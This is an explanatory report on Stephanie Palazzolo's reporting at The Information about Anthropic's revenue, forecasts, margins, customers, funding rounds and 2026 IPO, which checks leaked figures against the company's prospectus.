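# Stephanie Palazzolo's reporting on Anthropic's commercial growth and strategy

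## Who is Stephanie Palazzolo, and how does she learn what a private company earns?

Stephanie Palazzolo is a technology reporter at The Information, a subscription news site, and the lead writer of its artificial intelligence newsletter, AI Agenda. Since 2023 she has reported on what Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, earns and expects to earn, who funds it, who buys from it, and how it compares with its older rival OpenAI. Anthropic published no financial accounts until October 2026. Before then, outsiders depended on the company's announcements and on what reporters such as Palazzolo learned from people who had seen the figures.

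Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company makes Claude, a family of AI models, and its main customers are businesses. Some subscribe to the Claude chatbot, while others pay to use the models in their own products through an API, an interface that connects one company's software to another's. Customers can also get Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026).

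Anthropic presents itself as a company devoted to AI safety, and its legal form reflects that. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests with that purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. This did not look much like a plan for making money, and Byrne Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, admitted to having been slow to take the company seriously as a business because it seemed to be a more cautious and even less commercial breakaway from OpenAI.

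### From offering documents to AI Agenda

Palazzolo came to journalism from investment banking. Amir Efrati, The Information's executive editor, introduced her to the staff in a 2023 memo, which the business journalism site Talking Biz News published. He wrote that she had spent two years at Morgan Stanley, where she helped the bank win initial public offerings and worked on the offering documents, which a company gives investors before it sells them shares. Anthropic's prospectus is one of these documents, and its cover lists Morgan Stanley among the banks.

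Between the bank and The Information, she worked at Business Insider, where she covered new AI startups and the venture capital firms that wanted to invest in them. Efrati also mentioned her stories about cloud providers that fund their own customers, a practice critics call round-tripping. Anthropic became a prominent example because Amazon and Google have both invested in it and sell it computing. Her profile page at The Information lists Signal and Telegram contacts, which is common for reporters who want tips from people who would rather not use their work email.

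Palazzolo started at The Information on July 17, 2023, and the first issue of her newsletter, AI Agenda, went out a week later. In it she promised daily coverage with "science at the heart of our analysis" and "scoops on deals and people". The newsletter comes out on Monday to Thursday mornings. It is for paying subscribers, though The Information has offered newcomers a 14-day trial.

The newsletter covered money from the start. Its third issue discussed Anthropic's relationship with Google, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified in the Senate. An August 2023 issue, headlined "Revenue Is a Dirty Word in the Land of AI," described how generative AI startups were escaping the pressure other startups then faced to show strong financials. The newsletter still mixes news and commentary. On April 13, 2026, Palazzolo reported that Fleet, a startup that builds copies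 of popular apps for training AI models, had reached a $750 million valuation. In the next day's issue, she wondered why so many such companies had suddenly appeared.

However, AI Agenda is less and less a one-person newsletter. Palazzolo wrote 14 of the first 15 issues. Of the 20 that The Information published between March 16 and April 16, 2026, she wrote nine alone and one with two colleagues, and other reporters wrote the remaining ten. The page that lists all the issues still has "By Stephanie Palazzolo" at the top, but anyone who credits them to her by default will be wrong about half the time. She and other reporters still shared the newsletter in the autumn. In September, Aaron Holmes's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* covered a warning from Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, and in October, Palazzolo's *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better* previewed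 an unreleased model.

### How the figures get out

A private company generally doesn't have to publish its accounts, but it can release figures when doing so helps it. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round and disclosed that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Even after deciding to go public, Anthropic did not publish its accounts right away. It said on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and the public version appeared almost five months later.

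Finance staff, directors and existing investors see the figures in the meantime, as do prospective investors in the company's next round and their lawyers and bankers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from a trading platform for private shares and not the strongest source, cites press reports that Anthropic told investors it forecast its first profitable quarter, and had earlier warned them not to expect a profitable full year before 2028. Business partners also know a good deal. The Information reported in February 2026 that Anthropic gives Amazon about half of its gross profit on any sales of Claude that Amazon makes, so Amazon must at least know the sales it handles.

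Most of these people have some reason to care how the company looks to outsiders. An existing investor gains if a strong number attracts buyers at a higher price. A company raising money may be happy for the press to report its growth rate without an official announcement. Someone who declined to invest, or who works for a competitor, might want the losses reported. Readers of a published story can usually only guess why a particular figure was leaked. It is safer to infer that reporters get only the figures that somebody wanted published, or at least didn't mind seeing published.

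The Information describes its unnamed sources in stock phrases that hint at how close they are to the figures. In March 2025, Palazzolo and two colleagues there attributed Anthropic's revenue to "a person who has seen the numbers". This is a single source who claims to have seen the figures, and the wording leaves open whether the person works at Anthropic and whether the numbers came from a finance system or a slide for investors. A year later, Sri Muppidi, who covers AI companies' finances at The Information, explained OpenAI's bookkeeping by citing "a person with direct knowledge of its finances", which suggests someone closer to the accounts. Other colleagues cited "two people with direct knowledge of the companies" for a story on the coding startup Cursor. A source described as having "knowledge" rather than "direct knowledge" may only have heard the information from someone else.

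Two sources are better than one, but by less than it seems, because both may have read the same investor presentation and would then agree even where it is wrong.

### What the figures mean

The March 2025 newsletter opens by defining annualized revenue, or run rate, as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic's had grown from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $1.4 billion by early March. Dividing $1.4 billion by 12 gives about $117 million, which fits the newsletter's statement that Anthropic was generating "more than $115 million a month". The match shows that the reporters did the conversion correctly, but it doesn't corroborate the figure, because the monthly and annual numbers are the same information in two forms.

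Anthropic had not earned $1.4 billion over any twelve months, either. A run rate projects current revenue over a year, so it is well above the past year's booked revenue for a company growing this fast, and would be below it for a shrinking one. Companies also calculate run rates differently. OpenAI multiplies revenue from a four-week period by 13, Muppidi reported, and Anthropic's approach is similar. That covers 364 days, almost a year. Multiplying February's revenue by 12 would cover only 336 days and understate the annual revenue of a business with steady daily sales by about 8%. Augment adds that some companies annualize bookings (orders signed) instead of revenue.

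A projection is the company's own forecast, and companies often prepare more than one. For 2025 Anthropic had a "base case" of $2 billion in revenue and an optimistic case of $4 billion. Palazzolo and her colleagues wrote that the company would beat the first if its growth continued, but would have to speed up considerably to reach the second. Taking $1.4 billion as February's annual pace, revenue for the year would come to about $2.3 billion if monthly revenue kept rising by the same number of dollars, or about $3.5 billion if it kept rising by the same percentage. Both totals fall between the two cases, which is consistent with what they wrote. Both also rest on the same two months of growth, which is too little data to forecast a year's revenue with much precision.

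Revenue doesn't account for the cost of providing the service. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after those direct costs, which for an AI company are mostly computing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's revenue surge reportedly fuels talk of trillion-dollar valuation* put Anthropic's gross margin at minus 94% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. At those margins, the company spent $1.94 to serve each dollar of sales in 2024 and 60 cents in 2025.

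The last term, the valuation multiple, is what investors say a company is worth divided by its revenue. Palazzolo built an AI Agenda issue around it in January 2024, with a chart of eight AI startups, and told readers of The Information that the ratio matters more than the valuation alone. The multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. In mid-2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* in effect multiplied the $10.9 billion of revenue projected for the second quarter by four and got a multiple of about 22. At the same valuation, a hoped-for run rate of $50 billion by July lowered the multiple to 19.

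### Who reported what

When only The Information has a figure, Reuters and other agencies tend to publish a short item that credits the site, often noting that they could not verify the report. Smaller outlets then cite the agency. At each step, outlets drop some of the original wording, usually starting with the description of the source, and a figure that one person gave a reporter begins to look like common knowledge. They also drop the reporters' names. The March 2025 story was by Juro Osawa, Natasha Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, in that order, and the byline doesn't show which of them knew the person who had seen the numbers.

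Credit for a revenue figure can go to the wrong source even when nothing was leaked, as happened in April 2026. On Monday, April 6, Anthropic stated in its chip-deal announcement that run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The Information ran a news item by Muppidi at 3:25 that afternoon, Pacific time, under a headline that began "Anthropic Says". Muppidi also wrote a longer analysis for The Information, which added new information from internal December projections. In those, Anthropic expected to end 2026 at an annualized $32 billion, or $28 billion on a conservative view. Palazzolo wrote the next morning's AI Agenda, on why success was straining the company's supply of computing. Its first sentence credited the $30 billion figure to Anthropic.

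Others were less careful. The Decoder attributed the $30 billion to The Information, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates* attributed it to Bloomberg. The figure came from a press release, and Muppidi wrote the news item, but an unsigned profile, YesPress' *Stephanie Palazzolo*, states that she "broke the story" and that it "wasn't a press release". A reader who saw all of these might count several independent confirmations, when the only source was the company. These errors are unfair to Muppidi and make the number harder to judge. A company has to answer for a figure it publishes under its own name, though it also chooses when to publish. An anonymous source may pass on a number the company would have kept back, without having to answer for it in public.

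The paywall probably makes such errors more likely. Without a subscription, a reader can see the headline, the byline and the first three or four paragraphs of one of Palazzolo's newsletters, about 110 to 150 words. The archive pages show only a couple of sentences per issue. News writers put the main figure first, so the free portion usually includes the number and often the phrase about its source, but the qualifications tend to come later. For example, Palazzolo's colleague Muppidi mentions in the free opening of an April analysis that Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for sales through cloud partners, which affects which company is really ahead, but the details are behind the paywall. In her newsletter the same week, Palazzolo notes that developers were angry about new limits on how they could use Claude and suggests that the reason for the limits may be the bigger worry, but the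 free text ends before she explains it.

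## What did she report about Anthropic's revenue, and did the figures hold up?

Palazzolo co-wrote three stories that gave new figures for Anthropic's revenue, with Maria Heeter, Natasha Mascarenhas and Juro Osawa, her colleagues at The Information. Two reported current revenue, and their figures closely matched the accounts Anthropic filed in the autumn of 2026. The other reported a forecast that proved too low, as did most of the company's revenue forecasts.

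| Date | Figure | What it measures | Byline or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 26, 2023 | More than $850 million, up from $500 million three months earlier | Forecast run rate, end of 2024 | Heeter and Palazzolo, The Information |
| March 2025 | $1.4 billion, up from $1 billion at the end of 2024 | Run rate | Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, The Information |
| July 1, 2025 | $4 billion, up from $3 billion a month earlier | Run rate | Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, The Information |
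| November 4, 2025 | Close to $5 billion in 2025, up to $70 billion in 2028 | Forecast revenue | Muppidi, The Information |
| January 27, 2026 | Up to $18 billion in 2026, $55 billion in 2027 | Forecast revenue | Muppidi, The Information |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | Run rate | Anthropic's own statement |
| April 6, 2026 | More than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 | Run rate | Anthropic's own statement |
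| April 7, 2026 | $28 billion (cautious) or $32 billion | Forecast run rate, end of 2026 | Muppidi, The Information |

Heeter and Palazzolo had two sources with knowledge of Anthropic's finances, and wrote that it wasn't clear why the forecast had risen so much in three months. Reuters' short summary of their story, *Anthropic forecasts more than $850 million in annualized revenue rate by 2024-end*, included the sources and both forecasts but left out the uncertainty about the increase.

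The April 2026 article *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year* is by Muppidi, not Palazzolo.

### Checking the run rates

The reported run rates can be checked against Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2025. Dividing each by 12 gives monthly revenue of about $83 million for December 2024 and $117 million for February 2025, from the March story, and $250 million for May and $333 million for June, from the July story. If revenue grew by a steady percentage between those months, the total for January to June would be about $1.14 billion. The actual figure was $1.16 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The estimate uses round numbers, and some of the agreement must be luck, but an error of a third in a leaked figure would have been easy to notice.

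The annual pace of revenue rose from $4 billion at the start of July to roughly $9 billion at the end of December, a figure Anthropic gave later. The midpoint is $6.5 billion a year, or $3.25 billion for six months. Adding about $1.2 billion for the first half gives an estimate of $4.45 billion for 2025. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relayed that Reuters had found revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in a draft of the prospectus, 12 times the 2024 total. The estimate is about 3% below that figure.

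Later figures allow each quarter to be checked separately. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026), citing the prospectus Anthropic amended on November 2, gives revenue of $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $2.55 billion for the first nine months. That leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. A straight line from $4 billion to $9 billion would give $1.31 billion for the third quarter and $1.94 billion for the fourth, both slightly low.

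The $1 billion pace for the end of 2024 looks a little high. The original prospectus gave revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read*. Anthropic has since put revenue for the 2026 quarter at $16.96 billion, so it took in about $197 million in the 2024 quarter, an average annual pace of $790 million. December was presumably above that average. If revenue was already growing by 18% a month, as it did over the next two months according to the leaked figures, December's pace was about $920 million, which could fairly be rounded to $1 billion.

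The filing also bears out the usual objection that run rates exaggerate a fast-growing company's sales. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* called the July figure "yearly revenue", but Anthropic had taken in about $1.5 billion at most over the previous twelve months. At the end of 2025 the run rate was still about twice the year's actual revenue. As a forecast, though, the July run rate was too low. Anthropic took in almost $20 billion from July 2025 through June 2026, about five times the $4 billion run rate.

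The filing shows that the people who leaked the numbers passed on accurate figures, but not why they did so or what they left out. In July 2025, Palazzolo's newsletter acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI were burning "a tremendous amount of cash" but gave no amount. More than a year later, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported from the prospectus that Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025, almost twice its revenue for that period. A source could therefore have flattered the company with accurate figures by sharing its revenue and leaving out its losses.

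### The "wild" projections

That newsletter was *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, which Palazzolo wrote with Efrati in the same week as the $4 billion story. They argued that the companies' forecasts for 2025 might have sounded crazy six months earlier, but that both companies were now on course to meet them. They said readers therefore had to take the forecasts for the next couple of years seriously too, including an optimistic $85 billion in combined revenue by 2027. OpenAI's revenue had just passed a $10 billion pace, against a goal of $13 billion for the year. Anthropic, they wrote in The Information, should "easily pass" the $2 billion "base case" it considered most likely, and its optimistic forecast of $4 billion looked "well within sight".

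Their claim about the base case followed almost entirely from known figures. Anthropic had booked $1.16 billion by the end of June, and six more months at an annual pace of $4 billion would have added $2 billion without any growth. The $4 billion figure was more of a prediction, because reaching it required an average annual pace of about $5.7 billion in the second half. Anthropic exceeded it by almost $600 million.

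The inference from 2025 to 2027 was weaker. Beating one year's forecast shows that the forecasters were too cautious about that year, but that is thin evidence about a market two years away. Still, the conclusion has held up so far, at least for Anthropic's revenue.

| Forecast | Reported | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850 million run rate at the end of 2024 | December 2023 | About $0.9 billion to $1 billion | Too low |
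| 2025 revenue of $2 billion, or $4 billion at best | March 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Both too low |
| 2025 revenue close to $5 billion | November 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Too high |
| 2026 revenue of up to $18 billion | January 2026 | $33.2 billion in nine months | Too low |
| $28 billion or $32 billion run rate at the end of 2026 | April 2026 | Above $30 billion in April; second-quarter average about $46 billion | Both too low |

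The exception is the forecast of close to $5 billion, which Anthropic made in the summer of 2025 when it raised its most optimistic projections. That forecast was too high even though less than half a year remained, so Anthropic was not simply setting targets low enough to beat.

It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2027 and 2028. Early in 2025, Anthropic expected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its base case and $34.5 billion at most, according to *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*, Nair and Dey's Reuters summary of a story in The Information. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone came close to that maximum. By January 2026 it had raised its 2027 forecast to $55 billion, according to Dey (2026), *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports*, though Reuters could not immediately verify the forecast. The $70 billion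 that Muppidi reported for 2028 once looked the least plausible of these forecasts. Four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is $68 billion. That is a run rate, not a full year's revenue, but Anthropic would come close to the 2028 forecast if its quarterly revenue stayed at that level.

Growth did slow, however. In April, Muppidi (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Has Nearly Beat a Year-End Revenue Goal, Projections Show*, the newsletter version of the $100 billion story, that if revenue kept growing as it had since December, it would reach a $100 billion pace within three months and $2 trillion by the end of the year. Muppidi called the $2 trillion figure unreasonable because Anthropic had too few servers, the market was too small, and growth slows as a market fills up.

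Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 47% to $17 billion after rising 144% in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Lower prices and contract discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. The quarter's average annual pace of $68 billion was well short of $100 billion, but another quarter of 47% growth would raise it to almost exactly $100 billion, so Muppidi's headline may still come true.

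### Margins and cash

Anthropic was worse at forecasting its costs. The 40% gross margin that The Decoder gave for 2025 was 10 percentage points below the company's forecast, Muppidi reported, because the cost of running its models jumped as sales surged. OpenAI also missed its gross margin forecast, as Muppidi reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*.

The prospectus allows only a loose check of the 40% gross margin. Anthropic reports its revenue per dollar of computing costs, which it calls compute efficiency. Tully found that this rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. At a 40% gross margin, each dollar spent on serving customers would bring in $1.67, so the costs in the 2025 ratio evidently include a lot of other computing, presumably for training new models. The totals are compatible with that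 reading. A 40% margin implies about $2.8 billion in direct costs, while Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Dina's account of the draft.

Forecasts of when Anthropic would stop burning cash moved back and forth. Nair and Dey wrote that the company told investors early in 2025 that it had burned $5.6 billion in 2024, and that it expected to burn $3 billion in 2025 and stop burning cash in 2027. These numbers were unflattering, so not every leak promoted the company.

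The Information's archive lists a November 4, 2025 issue of AI Agenda by Palazzolo, Laura Mandaro and Rocket Drew, headlined "Positive Cash Flow Seems In Sight For Anthropic". A news item in The Information that evening put the date at "as soon as 2027", with $17 billion of cash flow in 2028. By January, Anthropic had delayed the date to 2028 because the costs of training and running its models were growing faster than revenue, Muppidi explained in The Information.

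Anthropic then generated cash earlier than expected. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025, Nolan reported. Subtracting capital spending of $482 million leaves about $3.45 billion. The November headline, which had looked premature by January, looked right by the summer. That could change, since these figures cover only half the year and Anthropic has committed to enormous spending on computing.

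### Operating losses and accounting losses

A company can have positive cash flow and still make a loss, because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. Anthropic's operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025. It shrank to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

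Anthropic had another operating loss in the third quarter, of $567 million. Nolan reported that the company attributes it mainly to expensive computing bought on short-term contracts. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges, more than three times the loss, for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. A few days before the amended filing, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) had cited Bloomberg for a margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion. That revenue was within 1% of the final figure, but the margin was four points too low.

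The losses in the headlines were much larger, at $42 billion for 2025 and $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. These are net losses, and most of the money never left the company. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. As the estimated value of the shares rose, so did the value of the debt, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The charge was about $34 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026.

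Without the charge, the 2025 net loss was $8 billion, almost exactly the operating loss. For the first half of 2026, the net loss without the charge was $8.3 billion, so other items outside the operating result must account for roughly $7.6 billion. The operating loss is still the better guide to whether customers' payments cover the cost of the business.

### Sales through cloud partners

Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic uses gross accounting, so when a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it records the full $100 as revenue and the partner's share as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud and records only its own share, which Muppidi put at 20%, or $20 of a $100 sale. The choice of method changes reported revenue and margins, but not profit in dollars.

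According to Cape Fear Advisors, the prospectus confirms that Anthropic books cloud-marketplace sales gross. Nolan reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those marketplaces.

In April 2026, Palazzolo wrote in The Information that Anthropic, with a revenue run rate of $30 billion, "may have surpassed" OpenAI, whose run rate had been $25 billion in February. Rim, in *Anthropic’s revenue run rate just topped $30 billion*, doubted that the comparison was fair, citing The Information's estimate that Anthropic could pay cloud providers about $1.9 billion in 2026, or roughly 11% of the $18 billion in sales it was then forecasting for the year. Subtracting the same share from $30 billion would leave about $27 billion, still more than OpenAI's figure. Muppidi cited a person with knowledge of OpenAI's finances who said that Anthropic's method of counting revenue would add only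 "the low billions" to OpenAI's figure.

The difference in dates affected the comparison more than the difference in accounting. At the end of February, Anthropic's revenue pace was $19 billion, well behind OpenAI's, so its lead in April came from about five weeks of growth. Palazzolo was right to write "may", because she was comparing an April figure with a February one. Anthropic's filing can't confirm OpenAI's figure, which still depends on Muppidi's source.

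## How did she explain Anthropic's customers, fundraising and rivalry with OpenAI?

In "The Bear Case Against Large-Language Model Developers", published on August 1, 2023, in the second week of AI Agenda, Palazzolo explained why companies like Anthropic might be poor investments. Google was reportedly planning to rebuild its voice assistant around large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude, and she asked readers of The Information which software companies would benefit most from the boom.

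She returned to the argument in a February 2025 article in The Information, "How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?", and wrote that the argument's predictions "seemed to largely come true". Model makers such as OpenAI had moved further into applications, and cheap releases from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others threatened profit margins.

The argument for such a bear case is that a developer spends heavily to train a leading model, but a competitor may soon release one that is nearly as good at a much lower price, or for free. Customers who use a model through an API can switch fairly easily, so the developer has to cut its prices and has little money left to train the next model. It can try to avoid this by selling finished products, but then it competes with customers who built their own products on its model.

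Cheap competitors did arrive, but so far they haven't stopped Anthropic from growing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Claude Opus 4 cost about seven times as much for certain tasks, according to VentureBeat, which warned that customers might leave quickly. But by Hobart's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose 48% in the last quarter of the year and more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. One possible explanation comes from a Menlo Ventures survey cited in the VentureBeat article, which found that businesses put performance ahead of price and moved to the newest models within weeks. Menlo isn't a neutral source, though, because the venture firm has launched a startup fund with Anthropic.

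Margins came under pressure in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, a research firm that summarized the filings, put the quarter's computing and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion. Revenue was 1.72 times that amount, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, whereas the bear case predicts that price cuts will reduce margins.

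Customers may become less willing to accept Anthropic's prices. In May 2026, Laura Bratton and Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that companies were willingly absorbing Anthropic's price increases, but ServiceNow, a business software company, had already used up its full-year budget for Anthropic's tools. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate pushback and quoted a complaint that some open-source models were as good "without the price tag". Palazzolo had noticed early signs of this in February 2025, in an issue headlined "CFOs Are Crashing the AI Buying Party".

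### Coding customers and competitors

Anthropic did not start out ahead in coding. Palazzolo compared eight coding assistants in August 2023 and began with GitHub Copilot, an early Microsoft product that ran on OpenAI's technology. Two years later, Menlo's survey of 150 technical leaders put Anthropic's share of the code generation market at 42% and OpenAI's at 21%.

Hobart's explanation is that programmers at the most AI-minded companies adopt new tools before anyone else and spend heavily on them. The top 5% of business users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend at least about 20 times as much per month as business users who don't have it. This figure overstates the typical gap because it compares the heaviest users of one product with ordinary users of others. Hobart adds that some of the software these programmers write calls an AI model itself, so Anthropic earns more revenue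 each time someone runs it.

In November 2025, Palazzolo reported in The Information that Claude Code had helped Brex, which issues corporate cards, write 80% of a new codebase. Brex announced a set of AI products that run on Claude the same day, so it was using Anthropic's models both to write software and to power its products. However, Brex had reason to talk up its methods while launching products, and one new codebase is weak evidence of how most businesses work.

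Coding startups such as Cursor could be both customers and competitors of Anthropic. In February 2025 Palazzolo sorted coding assistants into three classes, and in March she and Mascarenhas explained why investors might value the maker of Cursor, one of the best-known assistants, at $10 billion, four times its valuation three months earlier. Cursor bought access to Claude and resold it inside its product, so its growth brought Anthropic revenue. But Anthropic also sold programmers Claude Code, which they could use instead of Cursor.

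VentureBeat reported that in the summer of 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion revenue run rate, while Claude Code brought in nearly $400 million. Claude Code was growing fast, but it competed with two customers that together brought in three times as much, which put Anthropic in a delicate position. Both customers had some leverage because they also offered models from Anthropic's competitors, but dropping Claude would have meant giving up a model that many of their users wanted.

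In March 2025, Palazzolo wrote about the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic had released the previous November, and called it the company's "not-so-secret weapon". The protocol gives models a common way to reach outside data and tools, so programmers don't have to build a separate connection for each one. Because it works with any company's model, it can also make Claude easier to replace. Anthropic was presumably betting that agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would become useful enough to increase demand for all models, including its own.

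Anthropic took the same approach to office work with Cowork. Palazzolo's item in The Information on this "virtual coworker" called it "yet another example of Anthropic's push into enterprises" and described enterprises as Claude's main customers. Makers of office software could now be in Cursor's position, buying models from a company that also sells a competing product.

### What the filings show about customers

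The draft prospectus confirmed that Anthropic depended on a few buyers. Dina, citing Reuters, reported that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue and that many of its largest customers had no long-term contracts. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, puts each of the two customers' shares at 12%, or about $550 million.

Anthropic did not name its top two customers. Cursor and GitHub Copilot are the obvious candidates, but the evidence is weaker than VentureBeat's article suggests. 程 wrote that The Information had reported the $1.2 billion from these customers without confirming who they were, and that some investors had guessed Cursor and Copilot. If the investors are right, the two companies' share fell from about 30% of the run rate in mid-2025 to 24% of revenue for the whole year, because Anthropic's other business grew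 faster.

Anthropic has since come to rely less on its largest customers. Nolan reported that the top five together supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the top two supplied less than that. But the largest customers are paying much more. A quarter of that period's $33.2 billion in revenue is $8.3 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion for each of the five, or three times what each of the two largest paid in all of 2025. Losing one of them would hurt, though Sacra counted more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000.

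Anthropic has instead come to depend more on cloud marketplaces. Customers bought 11% of its products through them in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 程, and the share was still nearly half in 2026. The buyers are many separate businesses, rather than Amazon or Google themselves. But the cloud companies handle the orders and collect the payments, and they took about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. They also develop their own models. Palazzolo's stories about coding startups described an important group of buyers well, but if a cloud company began to favor its own models in its marketplace, that could affect far more of Anthropic's revenue than a dispute with Cursor.

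### From $60 billion to the stock market

In January 2025, Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a $60 billion valuation, more than triple its value about a year earlier. Palazzolo's profile page at The Information lists the report on these talks next to an AI Agenda issue headlined "Anthropic Makes OpenAI Look Cheap—Again".

The revenue figures support the headline. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2024 was $1 billion, so investors were considering paying 60 times revenue. Palazzolo and her colleague Cory Weinberg reported in March 2025 that ChatGPT alone had a run rate of at least $4 billion. OpenAI's most recent funding round, in October 2024, had valued it at $157 billion, or about 39 times the ChatGPT figure. This comparison is rough because the ChatGPT figure is two months too late and leaves out OpenAI's other products. Those errors shift the multiple in opposite directions, and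 neither is likely to be large enough to explain the difference between 39 and 60.

Investors who pay a high multiple are betting on growth, and Anthropic grew enough that by the end of 2025 the $60 billion valuation was less than seven times its run rate. Later investors paid far more for the company but less per dollar of revenue. In the table below, the August 2025 figures are from VentureBeat and the May 2026 run rate is from Quartz (2026). In the last row, the valuation is from AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and the annual pace is four times third-quarter revenue.

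| Date | Valuation | Annual revenue pace | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (talks) | $60 billion | $1 billion | 60 |
| August 2025 (talks) | $170 billion | $5 billion | 34 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 (share listing) | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

Between January 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose 16-fold and its revenue run rate rose 47-fold. Revenue growth therefore accounts for the whole increase in valuation, and investors paid about two thirds less for each dollar of revenue.

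Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, above the expected range, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic (2026) put the total raised at about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in the public offering, so nearly all the money went to Anthropic. Combs (2026) reported that the offering was the largest in history, overtaking SpaceX's.

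The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing. In November 2025 Palazzolo had examined why Nvidia kept backing new AI labs, including Reflection AI, to which it contributed $800 million of a $2 billion round. Investors in such labs hoped the labs would outcompete OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later Nvidia was also buying shares in Anthropic, so it stood to gain whether Anthropic or the newer labs did well.

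The shares started weakly and closed below $83 as late as November 25. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), they then rose for six sessions in a row to $121.04 on December 3 and will join that index on December 21. MarketWatch put Anthropic's market value at $1.58 trillion, only 5% above AP's figure for the listing. The share price had risen 46%, so the two must be using different share counts. AP's figure implies about 18 billion shares and MarketWatch's about 13 billion. The larger count may include shares that employees and others are entitled to but don't yet hold. Using the larger count, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on December 3, or 32 times its revenue pace.

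### OpenAI and Google

In April 2026 Palazzolo suggested in The Information that Anthropic might have passed OpenAI in revenue, with a run rate of $30 billion against $25 billion, though OpenAI's figure was from February. Fortune (2026) noted that Dario Amodei had said in a cover story the previous December that Anthropic, then valued at $183 billion, could become the largest AI company by revenue.

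Data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, showed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers for the first time that April, Axios reported. The data measured the number of customers rather than their spending, and Ramp's clients may not be typical. Anthropic had also passed OpenAI in valuation by the time it filed to go public, according to The Next Web. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

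In February 2025 Palazzolo pointed out that Anthropic was "noticeably absent" from the race to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI, Google and two Chinese companies already had them, while Anthropic was developing a hybrid model. A month later, after asking executives how much they used reasoning models in their products, she concluded that they might use them less than readers would think. If so, Anthropic probably lost little business by being late.

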